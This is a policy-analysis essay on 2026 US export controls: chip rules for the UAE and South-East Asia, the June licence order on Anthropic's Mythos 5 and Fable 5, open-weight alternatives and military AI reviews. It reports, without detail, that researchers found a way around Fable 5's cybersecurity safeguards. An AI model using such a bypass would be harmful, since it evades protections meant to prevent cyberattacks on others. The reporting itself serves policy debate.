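BIS moved the UAE into one of its most favoured country groups on 10 July 2026. The change extends beyond chips, allowing UAE government agencies to receive many military and space items without individual licences and Americans to support the country's missile and drone programmes in ways that previously needed permission. According to MacTech's *Apple and other companies will have easier access* (2026), which relayed Reuters, the UAE would be the only member of its new group outside the multilateral export-control regimes.

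The official reasons mix the three kinds of test. The Federal Register notice begins with alignment, citing the UAE's opposition to Iran, its defence partnership and its part in Operation Epic Fury, a recent American military operation. It then cites Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at over $1 trillion. It also calls the UAE a regional leader in carrying out strategic trade controls and mentions that an American export control officer works there with the local authorities. These last reasons concern capacity, and the officer may well have seen how the customs service performs. But the notice describes the rule as recognising the UAE's "commitment" to effective controls, which is weaker than having them, and it gives no count of inspections, seizures or prosecutions.

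For AI chips, BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted a list of approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes who is on it:

| Recipient | Basis for approval |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Named in the rule; state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Named in the rule; American headquarters |
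| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Named in the rule for 270 days; after that they must be "U.S. companies" or apply |
| Other companies | Application, judged case by case |

Only the last group faces an assessment that resembles a test of governance capacity. BIS considers each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" along with American security and foreign-policy interests, and must complete its review within 30 days. In that time it can read a compliance manual and check a company's history, but it probably can't inspect a large data centre and wait for it to correct any problems.

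G42 and Core42 can avoid this assessment after 6 April 2027 by becoming American companies. This would give American courts and regulators more power over them, which is somewhat relevant to diversion control, but it would not change the physical security or staff at their data centres. The UAE's armed forces have an even broader approval. They may receive AI chips without a licence, although American restrictions on particular end uses still apply, and the notice describes no review of how they test AI systems or supervise their use.

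The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the change to save about 50 licence applications a year. In its release on the rule, it also said that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American data centres. The investment firm MGX, another Emirati company, was not added to the approved list, but BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications for chips sent to the firm.

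### Remote access under the November rule

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule with narrower controls. Interim final rules take effect before the public comments on them, and this one came into force on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government had been divided over whether to issue it.

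The rule mainly targeted Chinese companies that rented the most advanced American chips in other countries. These companies could not import the chips, but renting them abroad had been largely legal. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, to companies from China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries.

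At 40 per cent of their peak rate, 758 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold at which the 2023 certification plan suggested licensing a model. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore applies well below the size of a frontier cluster. It is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let most companies buy each year without a licence.

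The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share workloads over a network, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting one system among several buildings. This makes it hard to assemble a large training cluster from small rentals. It is less of an obstacle to a company that only wants to run a finished model for its users, because separate sites can answer requests without being linked.

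According to Holland & Knight, the licence requirement also applies if the data centre's customer is an intermediary, such as a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese one. BIS added that an older control already covers chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including where that company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power from abroad. In its view, companies that had read that control more narrowly should report themselves.

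The rule encourages one part of diversion control, because suppliers must obtain records of a data centre's customer checks and an operator with good records can go on buying chips. This incentive also applies to American operators, because the remote-access control does not exempt them.

The rule makes an exception for computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social networks do, if the supplier reports it. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Katten found that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception by saying that operators serving ranking and recommendation systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

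Data centres that already rent a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule does not define "significant", and WilmerHale points out that it does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. It had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The new rule avoids this problem partly by treating a data centre's change of customers as a transfer of the chips themselves. If a court rejects that reasoning, the United States could still refuse to license the centre's next shipment, but it would have trouble punishing an operator for how it used chips it already owned.

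### Five countries with a new licence requirement

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

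According to a summary by National Law Review (2026), officials reviewing applications will consider American security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and its coordination with BIS on enforcement. The last two are criteria of governance capacity, and "effectiveness" requires more than a statute. Malaysia's government can learn from these criteria what American officials will look at, but not how good its controls have to be.

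Recipients with an American headquarters or parent need no licence in these five countries, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, the product, the quantity and its TPP. Amazon can therefore bring chips into Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company next door needs one, although both depend on the same customs service to stop shipments at the border. The exemption makes sense if the parent company's controls and its exposure to American law matter more than the host country's controls, but it means that a better-run Malaysian company could still have to wait longer than Amazon.

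The resulting treatment of destinations is as follows:

| Destination | Who needs a licence for advanced chips | How officials review applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and arms-embargoed countries | Everyone | Presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Recipients without an American headquarters or parent | Case by case |
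| UAE | Recipients not on the approved list | Presumption of approval |
| Saudi Arabia and others in the missile and national-security groups | Most recipients | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries | Mainly those serving or belonging to restricted companies | Depends on the control that applies |

Singapore would probably not rank below Saudi Arabia if officials had ranked these countries by the quality of their export controls. Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips. Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, while the UAE belongs to neither. Part of the ranking can be explained by the risk of diversion, which depends on trade routes and customers as well as on law. South-East Asia has a large market serving Chinese companies, so a good customs service there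 may face a harder task than a poor one elsewhere. That explains why Singapore needs watching, but not why applications for Saudi Arabia should start with a presumption in their favour. The agreements of 2025 seem a likelier reason for that presumption.

When a factory makes certain advanced chips for a designer, it needs a licence unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot be authorized, because that status is limited to designers from Taiwan and two country groups that exclude Israel. The UAE joined one of those groups in July. An Israeli company would therefore have to seek individual approval even if its security were excellent, whereas an Emirati company would not face that barrier.

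### Malaysia's response

Malaysia offers the best evidence so far on whether this kind of pressure builds the capacity to govern AI, because its data-centre industry is large and depends on both American chips and Chinese customers. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

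Before the November rule, the Malaysian government knew little about what happened inside these data centres. After allegations of smuggling, it began in July 2025 to require permits for high-performance American chips leaving the country. It did not require a licence to import them, and data centres did not have to name their users. Officials therefore had no register of imports to compare with the exports they had permitted. Nvidia's private terms did require its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and cap their Chinese business at 49 per cent.

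On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The plan came four days before the American rule, but Malaysian officials already expected new restrictions. They were also facing questions about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Because the threat of American controls and the scandal arrived together, it is impossible to say which prompted the plan, but the government had not produced one during years of ordinary growth in the industry.

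Johari's statements show why a register would be useful. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he said on 12 November that some tenants had rented space, imported chips and later re-exported them. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he said six days later that he had seen no documents showing re-exports, and that customs officials were looking for shipping records. If the government had recorded the chips on arrival, it could have started by counting how many were left.

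The planned disclosures may not go far enough for that. They will cover only chips under American export controls, and the government has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Electricity use can reveal when a data centre draws little power despite importing many chips, but not how many chips are there. In late November the ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thought this understandable because confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and those that provide only the building and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

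Malaysian ministers expect to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The American deadline for existing rentals falls in February, so the first licensing decisions will probably have to rely on checks by operators, their suppliers and American officials. If the bill creates a Malaysian inspectorate, many of the contracts that worried the US government may have ended or moved by the time it exists.

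Malaysia's government acted faster when it only had to follow an American decision. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, and Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host or serve them, as The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) reports. Two weeks earlier Johari had said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. His ministry later said that checks on the company were continuing. The instruction to data-centre operators was useful cooperation and should count in Malaysia's favour when BIS reviews licences. But it relied on a list of names from abroad, so it is little evidence of whether Malaysian officials could have found those companies themselves.

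Ministers did not contest the American conditions either. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia would comply and was tightening its controls. It also cites an estimate by the bank CIMB that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in a worst case where they disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of the capacity under construction.

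Malaysia can also reduce the rule's impact without governing any better. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the industry to shift towards American operators and customers, because recipients headquartered in the US are exempt from the new destination licence. Courting Google and Microsoft is a quicker way to keep chips arriving than training customs officers. If American companies end up with most of the computing power, less of it may leak to China, but the state's own capacity to govern might not improve.

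Cooperation also depends on the United States. Singaporean authorities complained on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Johari wanted the United States to tell Malaysia, before the chips arrived, which companies planned to import them, so that his officials could monitor their use. Neither country can trace a shipment it has not been told about, but BIS will judge both partly on how well they coordinate with it on enforcement.

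## The June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreigner used its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chip controls, even in their November 2026 form, depend on hardware being shipped abroad. Anthropic's customers had only hosted access and received neither hardware nor model weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order also made use of the main advantage of hosted access for a supplier, which is the ability to end it.

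### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, and both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models in cyber defence.

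Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence for transfers to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for all customers. Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

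Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported, in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, that these were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, citing a BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

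Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments the company made to the government. It would give officials early access to models that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse to them, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a voluntary security standard. It did not promise to screen foreign customers more closely. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose the licence requirement, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*.

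### Two accounts of the danger

The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller public defence. Rozenshtein summarises Sacks as saying that the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only when it refused.

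Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Anthropic also reported that evaluators at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

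Anthropic had a large commercial interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models it had tested, so others with the Amazon report could check the comparison. The government published no technical evidence. Its quick retreat fits either account. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, so officials may have got a real weakness fixed or used the fix to end an overreaction. Earlier in the year, the government had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is a reason to suspect other motives, but it doesn't show how dangerous the bypass was.

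The two sides were also applying different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do from controls on any model with a dangerous capability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic's defence relied on the first standard. Hoefer's best argument for the second is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is stronger for model weights than for hosted access, because a provider can shut off a hosted model, although users would keep any attack code they had already obtained.

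### Whether hosted access is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown examine on Mondaq. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

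BIS gives such instructions in private "is informed" letters, which take effect without public consultation. It has sent many to chip companies, usually about specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. BIS therefore usually considers the recipient, at least by name. But the June letter covered every foreigner, including people in countries that the regulation on military intelligence does not mention.

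Both grounds require an export, and Rozenshtein considers what it might have been. The model weights are the clearest candidate because they are an identifiable piece of technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, since American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Some of those employees might have been the people who could repair the safeguards.

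The licence requirement could also rest on the model's answers. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for attacking a computer network but not a translated letter or a contract summary. This reading could justify blocking some answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the provider's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

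The broadest reading, that any use of the model is an export, has the weakest legal support. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The vote suggests that House members thought BIS did not already have that authority.

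Officials have a good policy reason for wanting this authority. An intelligence service that can ask a model to find flaws in a power company's software gets much of what it would get from having the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that policymakers increasingly regard access itself as a possible strategic transfer. This concern is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that the Commerce Department already had the power.

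Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology, what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. One of Anthropic's customers, an American legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The withdrawal on 30 June ended the restriction but did not settle whether BIS had been entitled to impose it.

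Whether remote use counts as an export affects any plan to make hosted access depend on a recipient's governance capacity. If remote use is not an export, a government has no licence to attach conditions to. It would need a new law or have to persuade providers to put the conditions in their contracts.

### A list of approved users

The order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence agency. Officials relaxed it because of what Anthropic had done. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain partners use Mythos 5, and cited the company's progress in working with the government. He did not mention any improvement in the partners' own security or any assessment of the countries whose nationals would regain access.

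The letter exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while the French government's cybersecurity agency would still have needed a licence. Many of the approved organisations already belonged to Project Glasswing, according to a source quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions*, so the list partly reflected choices Anthropic had made earlier. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that nobody knew how officials had picked the companies or why they had excluded everyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

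One reported concern did involve a recipient. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*, citing WIRED, reports that officials acted after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company they believed had ties to China. Hoefer mentions a related single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with it.

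A recipient-based test would have begun with that company. Officials would have asked who owned and controlled it, which employees could use Mythos, and whether it would notice someone sharing an account or sending thousands of queries to train an imitation of the model. They would have asked what it did with the software flaws it found, such as reporting them to the software's maker or passing them to an intelligence service. They would also have asked whether a South Korean authority could inspect the company and punish misuse. If the answers were poor, Anthropic could have closed that company's account and left the others open.

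This would have been practical for Mythos 5, which had a small number of known customers, but not for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No government could examine each of them. For a mass-market model, officials have good reason to concentrate on the developer's safeguards, which apply to every user, but they could still have published the level of protection they required. Hoefer points out that CAISI was already testing frontier models under agreements with the main developers, but that no public standard specified which test results would lead to which restrictions.

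### Access for allied governments

The order of 12 June gave allies no special standing, and the list of 26 June consisted of American organisations. The first reports after the controls ended describe negotiations over access to Mythos but no published conditions for obtaining it. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, says that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with Project Glasswing, which the company had planned to extend to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on when its foreign partners could have the model.

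European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about Mythos. Meanwhile, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a wider dialogue on technology, which the EU expected to include frontier models, but Regnier added that European legislation was not open to negotiation.

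The UAE asked to help set the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included so that governments would apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A jointly agreed standard would set out what a recipient had to do, which the American letters did not. It would also give the UAE influence over requirements it would later have to meet.

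Political alignment with Washington did not bring access either. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. At the time, the United States was restricting their use of its most advanced models. The UAE's alignment brought it easier access to chips in July, but membership of Pax Silica gave the Europeans no comparable exemption for Mythos.

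Access to the strongest models remained limited after the export controls ended. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer can therefore use its own contracts to choose who receives its models, whatever the courts decide about export law.

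### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and security agencies are to write classified benchmarks to identify advanced hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing system, but this did not limit the powers the Commerce Department already claimed under export law.

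*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, argues that the shutdown made the voluntary review compulsory in practice. Its best evidence is that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch in early July. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market.

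The administration completed a detailed framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Under the framework, the government asks for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Open-weight models from American companies, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. The exemption matters little if open models remain well behind closed ones. But it depends on how a company releases its model, so it would also cover an open model that caught up. That model would go unreviewed even though nobody could withdraw it after release, as a provider can with a closed model.

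Two months later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied ministry that wanted Mythos could not look up what security it would need, or even whether better security would help. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the technical benchmarks classified but publishing a general threshold, so that developers know when a review applies to them. The government could do the same for recipients by publishing the security standards it expects foreign agencies to meet and keeping the details of its inspections secret.

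### Open-weight models as a substitute

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that revocable access pushes states towards models they can run themselves. Frontier models are becoming useful for defending hospitals, banks and power grids against cyberattacks. In June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to two of these models without warning and with no remedy under their contracts. Attackers do not face the same risk, because they can use open models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts. A state that depends on American models could therefore lose its best defensive tools while attackers kept theirs.

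Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. China built BeiDou and Europe, though an American ally, built Galileo, both at great expense. They think assurances about AI may be even less credible, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

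Few countries could build a frontier model. A single training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running such models. Running someone else's open-weight model on domestic servers is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for sensitive government work and essential infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

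Whether this is an adequate substitute depends on how good the open models are. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested its hacking ability, with these results as Woodward and Rogoyski report them:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on 41 recent browser-engine flaws | 32% | 24% for the best earlier open-weight model |
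| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | An average of 20 of 41 for the most capable closed models |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest closed models |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best closed models at difficult cyberattacks, though it could sometimes carry out an entire attack on a poorly defended network. The comparison probably overstates what a foreign customer would lose by switching to it, because the testers turned off the closed models' safeguards. In ordinary use, Fable 5's safeguards would block many of a security team's requests and pass them to an older model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

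Most governments could obtain the hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Sixty-four Nvidia H100s would have a combined total processing performance of about 1 million (64 × 15,800), a twelfth of the level at which the American rule of November 2026 restricts remote access. One such installation could serve a security agency, but a whole civil service would need many more.

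Open models also carry political risks. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on the use of Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, with enough chips to run them, rather than depend on a website or hosting company. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then switch off a ministry's model or make its use conditional on oversight, testing or respect for the law.

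### What the power to withdraw is worth

The June order also showed why hosted access is the easiest transfer to condition. Anthropic shut off two models worldwide within hours of receiving it. No supplier could have recalled chips, enriched uranium or armed drones so quickly. Hosted access can also be restored in stages, and the provider can monitor use between them. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse. A supplier that is unsure of a recipient can start with a few users and a limited service, then expand both if the recipient behaves well.

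The threat of withdrawal improves a recipient's conduct only if the recipient believes that good conduct will protect its access. In June, a well-run agency in Canada or Norway lost Fable 5 when everyone else did, and could have done nothing to prevent it. The loss gave the agency a reason to look for a second supplier, but no reason to improve its oversight of AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that the United States publish its criteria for restrictions, consult allies beforehand, and preserve access for their cyber defence agencies and essential services when it cuts off other users. The United States could still withdraw access, but its decision would depend on something the recipient can control. These measures would also slow the supplier down, which could be dangerous during an attack. The supplier could reduce that risk by continuing to suspend customers immediately if they are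 caught misusing a model, and giving notice before restricting whole countries.

It is too early to tell how many customers the United States has lost. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* claims that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries may turn to Chinese models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit if governments built around the American system. Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days, so many users may have waited instead of switching.

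A complete break also seems unlikely. In an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that relied only on open models would give up the strongest tools for the hardest security work, much as some drone buyers accepted less reliable aircraft when they changed supplier.

Governments are more likely to follow Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to use at least two hosted suppliers and keep an open-weight model in reserve. This would reduce a supplier's leverage but not eliminate it, because a customer whose account was closed could switch to a tested reserve and lose only the difference in quality between the two models. As open models improve, that difference may shrink, and governments may become less willing to accept inspections or change their laws to keep access to an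 American model.

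## What capacity would be assessed, and how

Governments are more likely to accept inspections if they know beforehand what the inspectors will look for and what they will gain from a good result. No American rule or agreement since 2025 has specified both for recipients across all three parts of governance capacity. A supplier could assemble most of such a test from existing standards.

| Part of the test | What the recipient has to be able to do | Standard to start from | Practical check |
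|---|---|---|---|
| Security capacity | Keep intruders and its own staff from copying, altering or seizing the system | The Diffusion Rule's data-centre standards | Hired specialists try to break in |
| Diversion control | Know where each item is and who uses it, and stop excluded users | The AUKUS test of comparable export controls | Inspectors count chips and place an order through an invented front company |
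| Use governance, civilian | Test a system before relying on it, and let someone outside the agency stop it | Impact assessments such as Canada's | Officials produce cases in which they changed or stopped a system |
| Use governance, military | Review, test, supervise and investigate the AI it uses in operations | Weapons legal reviews and principles for military AI | Reviewers examine a system with a planted fault |

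The practical checks matter most, because FATF's reviews found that countries pass laws much more readily than they enforce them. A scoring scale from 0 to 5 could reflect this. A recipient might get 1 for written rules alone, 2 for also having the staff and money to apply them, 3 for passing the practical check, 4 for a record of finding and correcting its own failures, and 5 for keeping up that record for several years under outside inspection.

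The supplier also has to decide whom to score. For a data centre, it should score the operator and its government separately, because the operator guards the servers, but customs officers watch the border and courts decide whether the police may demand access. For a weapon, the supplier would score the force that will use it and the ministry that supervises that force.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

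Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to states that buy weapons as well as to those that develop them. When a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject a weapon or restrict its use. For example, they might approve a target-recognition system for use against warships at sea but not against vehicles in a city.

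Few states seem to do this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that the protocol has more than 170 parties, but cites a 2019 article according to which fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel conduct them without having joined the protocol. Other governments may review weapons without announcing it, but even if the true number were twice the estimate, at least 130 parties would have no reviews. A supplier that insisted on a working review procedure would at first exclude most of the world's armed forces.

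The protocol leaves these reviews to each state. When governments negotiated it in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

AI makes the reviews harder. A model that ranks intelligence reports may not count as a weapon, yet its rankings can influence whom an army attacks. Developers update AI systems often, and Article 36 does not define "new", so each army has to decide which updates need another review. Reviewers have to predict how a system will behave even when its developers cannot fully explain its outputs. The company that built the system often holds the best test data, and contracts or trade secrets may keep reviewers from seeing it. The Lieber Institute article recommends asking whether international law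 regulates any of the system's functions, which avoids a long argument over whether the system is a weapon.

Buchan argues that reviewers must understand how developers trained an AI system and what its test results mean, although they do not have to be engineers. A commander and a legal adviser reviewing a complex system in the field may lack that knowledge and have no expert to ask.

An assessor could examine how a state reviews AI systems without seeing the results of individual reviews, which states often keep secret. It could ask who conducts the reviews, whether contracts give reviewers the supplier's test data, which software changes lead to a new review, and whether a review has ever stopped or restricted a purchase. It could also give the reviewers an invented system with a flaw hidden in its test results, such as an error rate that rises sharply for ambulances, and see whether they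 find it.

*Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) calls such reviews essential but insufficient. A review might approve a targeting system on condition that an operator checks every target. Whether operators do so depends on their training, their supervising officers and how much time they have.

### Independent testing of supplier claims

A company might tell an army that its system identifies armoured vehicles correctly 97 per cent of the time. The army needs to know which vehicles the company tested it on, in what terrain and weather, and how it classifies a tractor. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) conclude that a state's legal duties and policy commitments require it to maintain or oversee an independent capacity to test such claims. They also expect buyers to question whether they need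 AI for the task at all, and to make clear who is responsible for each procurement decision.

A state can employ its own testers or use an outside evaluator it trusts. In November 2025 the British Ministry of Defence launched a pilot "AI Model Arena", built with the British company Advai, which compares models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A smaller state might share a regional laboratory with its neighbours. An evaluator from the supplier's country would be cheaper but might be reluctant to fail one of that country's major exporters.

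The SIPRI study also recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols. An exporter could supply a targeting system only to an army that has set its own acceptance criteria and can refuse a delivery that fails them. Meeting this condition would be good evidence of use governance, because it would show that the buyer had thought about failure before it needed the weapon.

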